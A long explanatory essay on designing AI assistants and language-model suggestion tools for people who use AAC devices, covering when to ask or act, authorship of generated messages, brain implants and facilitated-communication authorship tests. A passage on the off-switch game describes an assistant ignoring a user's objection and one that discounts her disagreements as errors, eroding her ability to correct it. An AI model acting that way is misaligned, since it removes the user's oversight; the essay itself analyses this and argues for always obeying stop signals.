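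### What silence tells the assistant

In a common design, the assistant shows the user a draft and sends it after a minute unless the user objects. Whether silence amounts to consent depends on how easily the user could have objected. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure of its draft, and a user who agrees stays silent 95% of the time. If a user who disagrees objects in time 95% of the time, silence raises the probability that the draft is right from 80% to almost 99%. If a user who disagrees objects in time only 30% of the time, silence raises it to 84%. In the second case, silence is very weak evidence of approval, so the assistant should not save it as a record of what the user wanted.

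When a user ignored LookOut's question, it waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer if it was more confident that the user wanted help, or if it heard "hmmm" or "uh". This is not enough for a slow communicator, who may need minutes to make even a short objection. The time limit should be based on the user's own speed, and any sign of a reply in progress should stop the countdown. If time runs out, the assistant should leave things as they are. OpenAI's 2025 document similarly requires that permission to act on long tasks expire after a set time, and that the model then stop until the user renews it.

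Learning from a user's inaction adds to the problem. LookOut saved a message as relevant to scheduling if the user opened the calendar within a fixed period. If the user needed longer to open it, LookOut would have wrongly learned that they did not want help.

### How a question steers its answer

A person who tends to agree may say yes to both "Shall I cancel the physiotherapy?" and "Shall I keep the physiotherapy?", even though the answers contradict each other. If the stakes justify a second question, the assistant can reveal this by reversing the first. Offering a neutral choice ("Physiotherapy, your brother, or something else?") avoids much of the problem if the user can manage three options.

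The order of options also affects which one a user picks. Survey researchers have found that people reading a list tend to choose early options, while people hearing one, as screen-reader users do, tend to choose the last. In switch scanning, a late press selects the next item, so a designer should not put "delete" straight after "keep". Shuffling the options would even out these biases over time, but many AAC users rely on items staying in the same place. A reasonable compromise is to keep positions fixed, record the position of each chosen option, and investigate if users keep choosing one position regardless of which option is there.

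Leading questions do most harm when the person has no answer yet. If the man is still wondering whether he can face physiotherapy this week, he has no settled intent for p to describe, and "Shall I cancel it?" may make the decision for him. The rule for acting and asking assumes that the user already knows what he wants. An undecided person may need information, such as when the next free session is, or an hour without interruption from the assistant.

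### Why an uncertain machine has reason to defer

Assistance games model this problem more generally. A person and a machine work towards the same payoff, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. A machine is considering an action worth U to the person, but it does not know U. It can act and obtain U, switch itself off and obtain 0, or propose the action and let the person switch it off. If the person knows U and blocks only harmful actions, proposing is worth the expected value of max(U, 0). This is never less than the machine could expect from acting or switching itself off, and it is more whenever the machine is unsure whether the action would help or harm. Its uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to defer even without an order to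 do so.

That argument assumes that the person's objections are accurate. Suppose the action is worth 10 if the machine has understood correctly and −30 if it has not, and the person's yes or no comes through correctly with probability q. The machine should then defer only if the harm that correct objections prevent outweighs the benefit lost to accidental ones.

| Machine's confidence | Value of acting | Value of deferring, answers always right | Value of deferring, answers right 80% of the time | Deferring is better if q exceeds |
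|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 5.2 | 57% |
| 95% | 8 | 9.5 | 7.3 | 86% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 97% |

If the switch is 80% reliable, a machine that is 95% confident does better by its own estimate when it ignores the user, as the assistant did in the tea example. This benefits the user on average if the machine is well calibrated and has measured q properly. The danger is that a machine that estimates q by how often the user's answers match its own predictions will count each disagreement as her mistake. Her estimated reliability then falls, the machine defers to her less, and she loses the means of showing that it was wrong. Asking her questions with known answers avoids this circularity, because it measures her reliability without relying on the machine's estimate of what she wants.

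Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied the same trade-off in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* They proved that when people give mistaken orders, a robot that infers their underlying preferences can do better than one that follows every order literally. But its advantage shrinks or disappears when it misjudges what people care about or how error-prone they are. The researchers concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience. An assistant is likely to misjudge both with users whose preferences leave few traces in the data and whose signals change from hour to hour.

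It seems wise for the assistant to always obey a stop signal from these users, even if it was probably a slip, because being unable to halt a task is usually worse than having to resume it. Involuntary movements will cause some annoying false stops, and the remedy is to make resuming easier. Stopping must also leave the person somewhere safe. A wheelchair that halts on a stray press halfway across a road could put its user in danger.

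### Objections to deciding by numbers

Exact values for c and L are hard to set, and so is deciding whether a lost physiotherapy session is worth 40 simple questions. In practice only the ratio c/L matters, and a user can often express it by saying "just do it" about groceries and "always check" about messages to her daughter. The greater risk is that someone other than the user sets the ratio. If a care provider sets L very high for a trip to the pub, the assistant will question the resident every time he wants to go out, and the software will present the provider's disapproval as uncertainty about what he meant. L should include the loss, as the resident would judge it, of not getting what he asked for.

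The assistant should estimate d, how likely the user is to catch an error, from the task rather than from a diagnosis. A blind woman may catch every mistake in her calendar but very few in a description of a photo, so the assistant should not question her equally about both. If d came from a diagnosis, there would be a strong objection that it is unfair to ask more questions of people who miss more errors, since they are often the ones for whom questions are hardest. Where d is low, a reversible step or a more accessible way of checking usually serves the person better than another question.

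The rule also treats each question separately, but users experience them as a series, and people complain about constant confirmation. The tenth question in a morning is more of a burden than the first, and a tired user's yes is weaker evidence of what they want. A developer can account for this by raising c and r with each recent question. The assistant then saves its questions for the decisions with the most at stake.

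### How often models ask

Language models have tended to guess what users mean instead of asking. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues compared logs of people talking to chatbots with conversations between people. The models were a third as likely as humans to start a clarification, and early misunderstandings predicted later breakdowns. Asking the right question is a separate skill from solving the problem. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang gave models problems with one necessary fact missing and had them choose which question to ask. The models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50% of the time on logic and planning, and they often chose the wrong question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem.

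Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so the figures may not describe today's models, but they do show a habit worth testing for. A developer can test for it by giving the assistant matched pairs of requests, one clear and one with two likely meanings, and counting how often it asks a question on each kind. If the developer counted only the questions on ambiguous requests, an assistant that always asks would get a perfect score. The test should also vary the stakes, because an assistant that asks as often about a song as about a bank transfer is not weighing L.

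An assistant can guess correctly without understanding the request. Kunievsky and Evans point out that a reasonable answer may show only that the wording resembled something common in the training data. Their method of rewording requests suggests a simple check before acting. The assistant can expand "cancel Friday" into several full sentences and see whether its plan changes. If it does, the plan depends on words the user never typed, and the assistant should ask what the user meant. The plan may still be wrong even if it stays the same across every version.

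A model can say what it took the user to mean instead of asking or guessing silently. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) tested prompts that made implied intent explicit, for example by treating "I don't know how to start this assignment" as a request for guidance. Participants rated the resulting answers as more relevant and of higher quality than ordinary ones, and a new group more often preferred them in a direct comparison of selected pairs. The researchers had written the requests, so participants were not checking the answers against something they had wanted. Stating the interpretation also helps the man with the Friday appointments, because "I'm cancelling physiotherapy" gives him a chance to notice a mistake. If this raised the share of errors he catches from 30% to 60%, L would fall from 28.6 to 17.2 without his having to answer anything.

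### The laboratories' rules on intent

Companies that train general-purpose models publish rules on inferring intent, and an assistant built on such a model inherits the results of that training. OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its Model Spec when it revised the document in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes this change to models now taking more consequential actions and having to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

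The revised text limits this. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. A model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its forecast of what the user will decide as a decision already made. This is the right principle for somebody whose device can predict whole sentences. It should be applied with care, because a reminder to reflect also takes the user's time, and a woman who has spent eight minutes composing an angry email has probably thought about it.

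Some of OpenAI's earlier defaults suit fluent typists better than the users described here. The 2025 version told models to lean towards confirming before any consequential action if the user might have made a mistake, such as forgetting a "not". AAC users routinely leave out words to save effort, so nearly every message could look like a mistake. The same version had models assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants. This avoids trivial questions, but the assumption is based on what other people want. A developer can correct for both defaults by using what the assistant has learned about how this user writes and what they choose.

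The 2026 revision also lets users override the rule on controlling side effects, which they could not do before, and Mowshowitz regrets the change. It gives users some control over how cautious the model is. But if a request to drop that caution comes through an unreliable switch, or from somebody else at the keyboard, the assistant should confirm it at least as carefully as the actions it would allow. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

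Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should think and behave, gives similar guidance. Under it, Claude is meant to find the most plausible interpretation of a request, reading it neither too literally nor too liberally, and to seek clarification when the request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply can cause delays, Claude is encouraged to keep working and make its choices clear and reversible, but to pause before anything destructive. This is close to the act-ask-wait rule but has no numbers, which the developer has to supply for each user, because one person might restore a cancelled appointment in seconds while another might never find out it was cancelled.

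## Writing messages for people who use AAC devices

A language model in an AAC device can finish a word for the user or answer a spoken question on the user's behalf. The more the model writes, the less the user has to type and the less the user decides. Authorship is the degree to which a message's content comes from the user rather than from a helper or a model. The four kinds of help below are ordered from most user authorship to least.

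| Help | What the user enters | What the user still controls | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter or word | The message, piece by piece | Every word | The user settles for a common word because it is on offer |
| Expanded abbreviation | The first letter of each word | The number of words, their order and their initials | A different sentence fits the same letters |
| Rewritten short input | A few words | The gist | The model adds details or a tone the user did not want |
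| Whole reply | Nothing, or a topic | Whether to say it | The user appears to hold an opinion that came from the model |

### Predicting the next word

AAC devices can predict letters and words for people who spell, and symbols or speech sounds for people who do not read. Frisch and colleagues report that large language models improve the letter and word predictions. The user approves each word before the next one appears, so the message stays close to what they meant. Checking a bad prediction takes only a glance, but that glance matters more for people who type with their eyes, because they have to stop typing to read the list.

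Even word prediction met with an early worry that it was "putting words in people's mouths", as Pease and Griffiths recall in *Expressing Authentic Voice within Co-Creative AI Partnerships*. The worry is partly justified. A man who would have typed "grim" may take "bad" because it is already on the screen, and if he does that all day he will sound more like everyone else. But he can see this happening and can refuse any word.

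Newer systems often put word and sentence predictions on the same screen. *MindChat* (2025) describes a speller that people operate with brain signals. Its language model offers five candidates for the current word, along with two complete sentences. Both sentences build on the model's first guess at the word, so if that guess is wrong, both are likely to be wrong.

### Expanding first letters

Typing only the first letter of each word cuts a six-word sentence of 30 characters to six keystrokes. In *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication*, Lacosse, Tano and McNamee (2026) tested how often a model could recover the full sentence. They left ten common words whole, including "the", "you" and "not", because a keyboard can have a key for each. They reduced all the other words to their first letters and asked Gemini 3 Pro for its five best expansions.

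The researchers added context in layers. They first gave the model only the abbreviation, then added why the person was speaking, for example to request something or to share news. The third layer gave the speaker's emotion and how explicit the wording was. The fourth listed the objects in view and marked the one the speaker had in mind, and the last described the whole scene. With context, the intended meaning was among the five candidates up to 88% of the time, about twice as often as without it.

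No AAC users took part in this simulation. A language model wrote the sentences, and another model judged whether a candidate meant the same as the original. The sentences were unusually easy to recover because the first model had written each one to fit the same motive, emotion and object that Gemini later received as clues. A real device would have to guess these clues from camera and microphone input. The best result was 73% on the opening lines of 150 conversations that crowdworkers had written about photographs. The abbreviations contained no typing errors, and the researchers acknowledge that real users make mistakes and abbreviate in their own ways.

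Even at 88%, about one phrase in eight is missing from the list. If misses are independent, a user who sends ten messages has a 72% chance of meeting at least one. With each miss, the user reads five sentences, finds none is right and then has to type the message in full. The 30-character sentence would take about 10 keystrokes on average at 88%, 15 at 73% and 23 at 44% (roughly the rate without context). These averages don't include the time spent reading the suggestions.

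A plausible but wrong expansion can do more harm than a complete failure, because a tired user may accept it. For example, "n t" could stand for "no thanks" or "next time". Spelling out "not" in full is a good safeguard, and a designer could extend it to "no", "never" and "don't".

Lacosse and colleagues suggest that sensing the user's mental state could improve the expansions. Withholding the speaker's motive, emotion and explicitness lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on the generated sentences. But people may not want a device to read their feelings. *Your voice is your voice* (Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which users preferred choosing their own synthetic voice to having a system choose it from their facial expression.

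In a second experiment, Lacosse and colleagues supplied context to a smaller open model by changing its internal activations instead of its prompt. This worked about as well as prompting for motive, emotion and explicitness. However, a device can display a prompt such as "speaker is frustrated" and let the user delete it, an advantage the test did not measure. Changes to the model's activations are much harder for the user to see or correct.

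### Rewriting a few words

Some models go further and turn a few words into a full message. In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) had 12 AAC users try live suggestions for extending a short reply, answering questions about themselves and asking for help. Participants thought the generated phrases could save time and effort, but wanted them to reflect their own style. Models have improved greatly since then, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but matching a user's style is still hard.

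Xu and colleagues cite KWickChat, a system that builds sentences from keywords. It cut keystrokes by about 71%, even with GPT-2, a model from 2019. In their own app, Speak Ease, the user chooses a conversation partner and an emotional tone, and GPT-4o rewrites the input to suit both.

Some AAC users type "I am angry" before the sentence they want to say, because the synthetic voice cannot sound angry. Letting them choose a tone could spare them this step, but it also gives the model more room to add things. Suppose a woman enters "tired" and her device produces, "I'm so sorry, I'm a bit tired tonight, could we do this another time?" The model added the apology and the suggestion to meet another time, when she may have been explaining why she was quiet. To catch this, she has to read the whole sentence before the device speaks it, which uses up some of the time she saved.

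These additions tend to shift messages in the same direction. Pease and Griffiths warn that language models learn mostly from the writing of people without disabilities and may push users towards that style. Frisch and colleagues make a similar point about systems that force users into one register on every occasion. A model that is always polite is worst for users who are blunt or eccentric.

### Whole replies, and a test with jokes

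A model with access to the conversation can write a reply without any input from the user. Pease and Griffiths describe the danger that a device will "talk for" its user while others take the words as the user's own thoughts, a concern familiar from facilitated communication. The user can still refuse to say the reply, but whether they do depends on how long it would take them to write their own.

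Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2025), in *Why So Serious?*, studied this choice with jokes, which usually fail if they arrive late. They interviewed seven AAC users, then had five of them try out interfaces in staged conversations with a researcher. All the interfaces transcribed the conversation and suggested funny remarks, but they asked for different amounts of input:

- Full-auto offered one joke and needed no input, though the user could edit it or ask for another.
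- Keywords let the user steer the joke with words taken from the last few sentences.
- Context Bubble Selection let the user choose which earlier remark the joke should respond to.
- Wizard asked for keywords and then associations with them, and spoke the chosen joke at once, with no chance to edit it.

The researchers concluded that AAC users will give up control for speed when timing is critical, but this conclusion rests on very few people. All four people who tried Full-auto, which suggested jokes, rated its effectiveness as neutral or better, and two liked it best for its simplicity. The other two hardly used its jokes. One asked for a new joke at least 24 times, used three after editing them, and otherwise typed their own. The other typed everything, probably because his eye-gaze keyboard covered the suggestions. Context Bubble Selection, which gave users more control, scored best for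 timing and for matching what they meant, although they found it less helpful for producing jokes.

The researchers contrast their finding with earlier studies, in which AAC users were reluctant to leave decisions to AI but were under no time pressure. Someone who types ten words a minute needs a minute to write a ten-word joke, so if they don't use the model's joke, they may not get to make one. AAC users also make compromises like this without AI. One interviewee said you sometimes have to "sacrifice what you would want to say" because it is too long.

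The stakes of a question matter as well. When the researcher asked one woman what she thought of pineapple on pizza, she let Full-auto answer, and it compared the taste to "a funky dance party in your mouth". She said later that the AI "matched my intentions and also influenced it". The reply didn't establish whether she likes pineapple, but that hardly matters. If the question had been whether she wanted to move house, a quick answer from the model would have been unacceptable. A device could offer whole replies during banter and withhold them when someone asks for a decision, though it would sometimes mistake one for the other.

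### A model trained on one user's messages

If generic suggestions sound wrong, one remedy is to train the model on the user's own words. Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026) tried this in *I, Robot?* with Tobias Weinberg, the lead author of both studies. He has used AAC for more than a decade, usually by typing on his phone and showing people the screen. He logged his side of every face-to-face conversation for seven months, and the team used the 19,764 messages to fine-tune GPT-4.1-mini. For the next three months, the model offered a continuation in the text box after almost every word he typed.

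He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3%. In those messages he accepted 7.5 words on average, but most often just one. If his messages were as long as in the first phase, the model contributed about 2% of his words. In 114 of the 153 cases he accepted everything the model suggested, which the paper treats as a sign of strong alignment. That interpretation seems generous, since it leaves out the messages in which he accepted nothing.

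Messages with accepted suggestions averaged 41.7 words a minute, compared with 31.4 for the rest. The speeds varied enormously, and the difference may partly reflect which messages he wanted help with. The model was good at describing his research. On a visit to a technology company's laboratory, he accepted nine suggestions in full, which supplied 74 words. The model also followed his switches between English and Argentine Spanish. While helping a friend debug code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two, which supplied five words. At an airport, he rejected all 130 suggestions.

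These results may not apply to slower users. At 31 words a minute, Weinberg could usually finish a sentence himself before a suggestion was worth reading. A person who types two words a minute has a much stronger reason to accept a suggestion, even one that is only roughly right. Weinberg once accepted a completion because it was accurate, although he had not intended to write it, and a slower user might do so many times a day.

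The effects on Weinberg's privacy and behaviour are more informative than the acceptance rate. Within two weeks of starting to log his messages, he was swearing less, avoiding gossip and dropping some of his darker jokes because he did not want the model to learn them. When he needed to complain about a neighbour, he went back to his old notes app. The team then removed messages that he did not want to disclose, and an automatic filter removed another 269 as potentially offensive. He chose to do any swearing and dark humour himself, since he did not trust the model to judge when they were appropriate. The model was therefore trained on messages that were more polite than his usual ones.

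The model also suggested private facts in conversations where they were inappropriate. It tended to suggest his religious background when he introduced himself to academics or chatted with a colleague about the weekend. When he began telling someone about his family history, it filled in correct details that had appeared only once or twice in his messages. Such mistakes were likely because the model was trained on his conversations with friends, colleagues and strangers, but based each suggestion only on the message he was typing, with no information about who he was talking to.

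His friends often read his screen while he typed, which kept the conversation moving. With the model, they could also see its suggestions, and they sometimes mistook these for his own words before he had accepted anything. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." This happened even though he accepted very little from the model, because the friend was reacting to suggestions on the screen that the user had not chosen.

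Weinberg's diary was fairly positive overall. On average, he rated his control over how the app represented his voice 3.94 out of 5. He designed the study, was its only participant and helped analyze the data, and the paper does not claim that his experience is typical. It limits its conclusions to literate users without cognitive impairments who can review the model's suggestions.

### Children, and words that somebody else chooses

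Many AAC users fall outside those limits. A young child who is still learning to use symbols cannot read a sentence to check it. If she presses "dog" and the device says "I want to stroke the brown dog", she may not notice that it has said more than she did. The adults then respond to the longer sentence, and she may learn that the button means the whole sentence. It is therefore even more important that a beginner's device say only the word she selected.

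Adults influence her messages even earlier, when they decide which words the device contains. One common format is the visual scene display, a photograph with hotspots that speak a word when touched. A therapist may make one during play. Zastudil, Holyfield and colleagues (2025), in *Helping or Homogenizing?*, tested whether AI could help make these displays. Sixteen trainee speech therapists each made two displays with ordinary software and two with a prototype in which GPT-4o suggested the hotspots. They worked from photographs and descriptions of hypothetical children, one of whom loved vehicles and playing with his sister Cara.

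| Measure | Ordinary software | With AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per display | 77 seconds | 63.5 seconds |
| Displays with the recommended two to four hotspots | 60.5% | 40.6% |
| Hotspots about the people, activities or social interactions in the scene | 95.7% | 85.0% |
| Hotspots with a single word | 78.7% | 91.5% |
| Hotspots for social closeness | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| Different hotspots, out of all those made | 51 of 94 | 56 of 153 |

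The trainees worked faster with AI and were more confident in their displays. The AI's suggestions helped with single words, which suit beginners. But although the trainees made 59 more hotspots with the AI, the number of different hotspots rose by only five, and hotspots for social closeness fell from about five to one.

Zastudil and colleagues interpret the trainees' keeping 62% of the suggestions unchanged as over-reliance. That may be a little harsh, since the trainees also deleted a third of the suggestions, mostly irrelevant ones. What the AI left out is a bigger problem, because trainees can easily delete a bad suggestion but have to think of a missing one themselves. The AI had no information about the child, so the trainees had to supply details such as Cara's name.

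The coders classed no hotspot in either condition as expressing a want or a need. The words passed on information, mostly by naming things and actions. A child can turn "truck" into a request by pointing, but has no such easy way to say "stop" or "go away". Therapists could add a few fixed words for refusing, asking and greeting to every display, whatever the photograph shows. No child used the displays, so the study cannot show how any of this would affect children. Zastudil and colleagues expect that parents, who lack a therapist's training, would rely on the suggestions even more.

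### Speech implants that use language models

Brain implants can give people with severe paralysis a much faster signal. Electrodes record brain activity as the person tries to speak, and software estimates the sounds they are trying to make. A language model usually helps turn those sounds into words, so what people commonly say can still influence the result, as it does in speech recognition.

Casey Harrell, who has ALS, has used such an implant at home for nearly two years. Ya Libnan's *AI helped a man with ALS speak nearly two million words* (2026) reports that he has produced more than 183,000 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute. That is more than 30 times the average rate for switch scanning. At that speed, he has time to correct the software when it is wrong.

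Constantin's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (2026) puts the accuracy figure in its headline, but *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review, notes that the 99.2% comes from tests in which Harrell copied sentences the researchers gave him. The ratings of his everyday conversation include sentences that he had corrected. His sentences average about 11 words, so even at 99.2% accuracy, roughly one in twelve would contain an error if errors fell at random.

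The review also discusses how much the brain signal adds to what the language model would predict on its own. Researchers can test this by running the model without the signal, or by giving it shuffled signals or noise. In Harrell's case the signal must contribute a great deal, because no model could have guessed two years of his conversation. Its contribution is less clear for weak recordings made from outside the skull, where a fluent sentence may come more from the model than from the person.

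Two more recent results point towards freer speech. Paradromics (2026), which makes a fully implanted device, announced in September that its first participant had chosen her own words, answered open-ended questions and spoken to her grandchildren by phone. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes a system that turns brain signals directly into a voice, with a ten-millisecond delay. In a reanalysis, listeners could understand 94% of the words. A system that fast has to start producing speech before the sentence is complete, so its mistakes may tend to sound like slurred speech, which a listener can ask about, rather than a clear but wrong word.

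A brain implant does not guarantee that the words come from the user. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* reports that Bradford Smith, who has ALS and a Neuralink implant, uses the chatbot Grok to draft his replies on the social network X. Smith can use his brain signals to choose a reply that Grok wrote, but its authorship is as uncertain as if he had selected it by tapping on a phone.

### Design choices and what they cost

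With one extra tap, Weinberg's app let him accept a suggestion up to any word he chose, so he could keep the first three words and drop the rest. On a switch-scanning device, stepping through a 12-word suggestion to reach the right cut-off could take more time than the suggestion saves. A designer could instead offer just the next word, the next phrase and the whole sentence, each in a fixed place.

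Separate profiles for different settings could keep family history out of a job interview. Weinberg and colleagues propose several small models that each reflect one side of the user, and Frisch and colleagues suggest modes for friends, interviews and doctors. Switching profiles by hand gives the user one more thing to operate. To switch automatically, the device has to detect who is present, which probably requires a camera or microphone, and Frisch and colleagues leave open whether users or the people around them would accept that. Location is a poor substitute because conversations in the same place can vary widely. One evening in a bar, Weinberg went from discussing chords to asking after a friend's sick father. A simpler protection is to block subjects such as religion and health until the user types something about them.

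Hiding suggestions from the communication partner, the person the user is talking to, prevents the confusion that Weinberg's friends experienced. But the partner can then no longer read along, and if they see nothing at all, they may not realise that a message is coming. A second display could show the partner only the words the user has accepted and a sign that the user is still writing. On a single phone, the user needs a quick way to turn suggestions off, which Weinberg's app provided.

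Suggestions could also appear only when the user wants ideas. Weinberg found them distracting when he knew what he wanted to say and more useful when he was still working it out. The paper proposes using typing rhythm and pauses to distinguish these situations. That might work for a fluent typist, but a switch user pauses before every letter, so a button for requesting ideas would be more reliable. For some users, showing the transcript may be enough. A participant in the joke study found that seeing it helped her think of jokes, which she could then write herself.

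Every device also needs a way to type any message, including names, passwords, insults and nonsense. The keyboard should stay where it is when suggestions appear, and the model should never "correct" what the user spells out in full. Typing has to work offline too, since Weinberg's suggestions failed on a camping trip and several participants in the joke study preferred software that does not need the internet. Users also need to be able to type without the device keeping a record. Weinberg could go back to his notes app when he wanted to complain about his neighbour, but many AAC users have only one device they can operate.

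## Testing whether a message is the user's own

A user who reads well can reject a suggested sentence, but if a user cannot read, or nobody knows whether they can, a fluent message on their device is poor evidence that they wrote it. Therapists and families have argued over this problem since the early 1990s because of facilitated communication (FC), in which a helper supports the typist's hand or arm. FC is the best-studied case of over-interpretation, and the test that exposed it can be adapted to an AI device.

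### Helpers who did not know they were writing

Rosemary Crossley, a teacher, devised facilitated communication for people with autism, cerebral palsy and other conditions that make speech difficult. The helper was supposed to steady the typing finger and draw the arm back after each letter, without choosing the letters. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow recount in *Clever Hands* (2003) that people who had never spoken seemed to type sentences and even long reports. In 1991 Biklen and colleagues described 22 people typing this way in everyday settings, and took unusual spellings, odd phrases and facts that the helper supposedly did not know as signs that the messages were genuine. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi object in *Authorship in facilitated communication* (2014) that the typing process itself could produce odd spellings. Also, nobody had controlled what the helpers knew.

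That same year, staff at a centre for people with autism in Schenectady, New York, became interested in FC. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An experimental assessment of facilitated communication*, tested the 12 residents who were best at it, with nine of their helpers. The residents saw pictures of familiar objects and typed the names, while the helper saw the same picture, a different one or none. When the pictures differed, the residents typed correct names only for the helper's picture. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, an article on a website that opposes FC, adds that the team had expected to find at least some evidence for FC. It reports that none of 180 trials produced a clearly correct answer to the resident's picture, presumably not counting trials in which both people saw the same picture.

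A message-passing test checks whether something the user knows, but the helper does not, appears in the message. Other researchers soon got similar results. Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) tested 21 people before and after 20 hours of training in facilitated communication, with helpers who could not see or hear the questions. Some helpers had reported new abilities during the training, but none of the 21 showed any in the test.

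Saloviita and his co-authors tried to answer the complaint that such experiments are artificial. They tested all 11 children who regularly used facilitated communication at two Finnish schools. The school's own speech therapist ran the sessions, and the helpers closed their eyes instead of sitting behind a screen. Approximate answers counted as correct, and the therapist stopped if a child or helper seemed uncomfortable. When the helper knew the answer, 81 of 100 responses were correct. When the helper did not, only 3 of 190 were even partly correct. In a reading task where the child and the helper saw different words, the helper's word appeared in 35 of 72 answers.

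None of the children who tried could type their own name while the helper's eyes were closed, including a boy who could write his with a pen. The therapist then quietly turned the paper keyboard face down. Two children turned it back over, and the others carried on "typing" on the blank side with their helpers. One girl typed nonsense with a helper but correctly described a teddy bear eating honey when she typed alone, so facilitated communication had concealed an ability she already had.

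The helpers were almost certainly sincere. Wegner and his co-authors asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions at random, and the students still got 82% of the easy ones right, against 54% of the hard ones. In later experiments, participants tried to sense the answers of another person, who was working with the researchers and had not heard the questions. In some cases they tried to do this from slight movements of the person's fingers on a keyboard. The participants tended to answer correctly and often credited the answers to the other person. People can evidently use what they know without meaning to, and if someone else could plausibly have produced the answer, they may believe that person did. A helper's sincere belief that a message came from the other person is therefore no evidence that it did.

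*Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a systematic review commissioned by the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, found unequivocal evidence that helpers write the messages. Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, found 18 more papers, but none contained a new test of authorship. They counted at least 19 organisations that warn against facilitated communication. Facilitated typing has produced false accusations of sexual abuse. Schlosser and Prabhu (2024), in *Interrogating Neurotypical Bias in Facilitated Communication, Rapid Prompting Method*, describe a helper who ended up in court after taking a disabled man's facilitated messages as consent to sex.

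### Letterboards, which nobody has properly tested

In newer methods such as the rapid prompting method and spelling to communicate, the helper holds up a letterboard or tablet and encourages the user with words or gestures, but doesn't physically support the user's pointing. More than 100 clinics and schools teach FC or one of its variants, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* (2026). A helper who never touches the user can still influence the result by moving the board, prompting, or misreporting the letters. Schlosser and Prabhu cite a video in which a transparent board made the user's choices visible, and the helper repeatedly called out letters the user had not pointed to.

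In July 2026 Schlosser, Shane and colleagues published *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*. They searched more than 5,800 records for controlled tests of who writes the messages and found none that qualified. Schlosser and Hemsley also found none in an earlier review, *Rapid Prompting Method and Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2019), and acknowledged that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of effect.

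Researchers have tested FC repeatedly, and its messages have failed, but no one has published an adequate test of letterboards. One message-passing study was due to appear in 2018, but a mother who had acted as her son's helper withdrew her consent because other people could have identified her. The Transmitter reports that the study's abstract, which is still online, describes no evidence of authentic communication. Because the study was withdrawn and covered only one pair, it cannot settle whether letterboard messages are the user's own.

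Schlosser and his colleagues nevertheless want people to stop using letterboard methods, or not to start, until independent tests support them. They point to the similarity with FC and argue that the burden of proof is on those who promote a method. *Empty Reviews are not Context-Free* also argues that the results for FC and the high stakes justify caution rather than neutrality. Caution is a sensible default for any message that could decide where someone lives or what treatment they receive. The case for it is weaker when it means not teaching someone to type while researchers find out whether the messages are theirs.

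Supporters of the letterboard methods object to how the review chose its evidence. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Facilitated spelling* (2026) points out that the reviewers predicted in their registered plan that they would find few or no studies. Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, complains that they excluded eye-tracking, movement analysis and studies of writing style. He compares this to judging whether six-month-old babies understand that hidden objects still exist by counting only recent studies in which the babies reach for one. Both sides have personal or professional stakes in the dispute. Jaswal's child uses spelling to communicate, and some of the reviewers develop competing devices or testify as experts in court cases about FC.

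The excluded methods do provide evidence, but on a different question. Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020), in *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, recorded nine letterboard users as they answered 24 questions about a text that their assistant had read aloud. The users pointed to about one letter a second, and 94% of the letters were correct. On average, they looked at 71% of the correct letters before pointing to them (individuals ranged from 32% to 99%), usually about half a second ahead. Like fluent typists, they slowed down between words and were faster on common pairs of letters. The researchers argue that nobody could follow subtle cues for 26 different letters at that speed.

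This makes a deliberate letter-by-letter code hard to believe, but it does not rule out the assistant's influence. The assistant knew the text and the questions, and held the board in the air. Schlosser and Prabhu argue that a single cue could have guided both the eyes and the finger. The typing rhythm is also ambiguous, because an assistant who spells English fluently could pause between words and move faster through common letter pairs. The experiment would be much more informative if the researchers put the board on a stand and kept the assistant out of the room while the user learned something to report.

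Studies of style and movement have a similar limit, because a user may well contribute to the typing without having decided what the message says. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* finds traces of both the user and the helper in text written through facilitated communication (FC), but its methods cannot separate the user's content from the helper's. Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021), in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, report motion-sensor measurements from a single case.

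### Whether the test is fair

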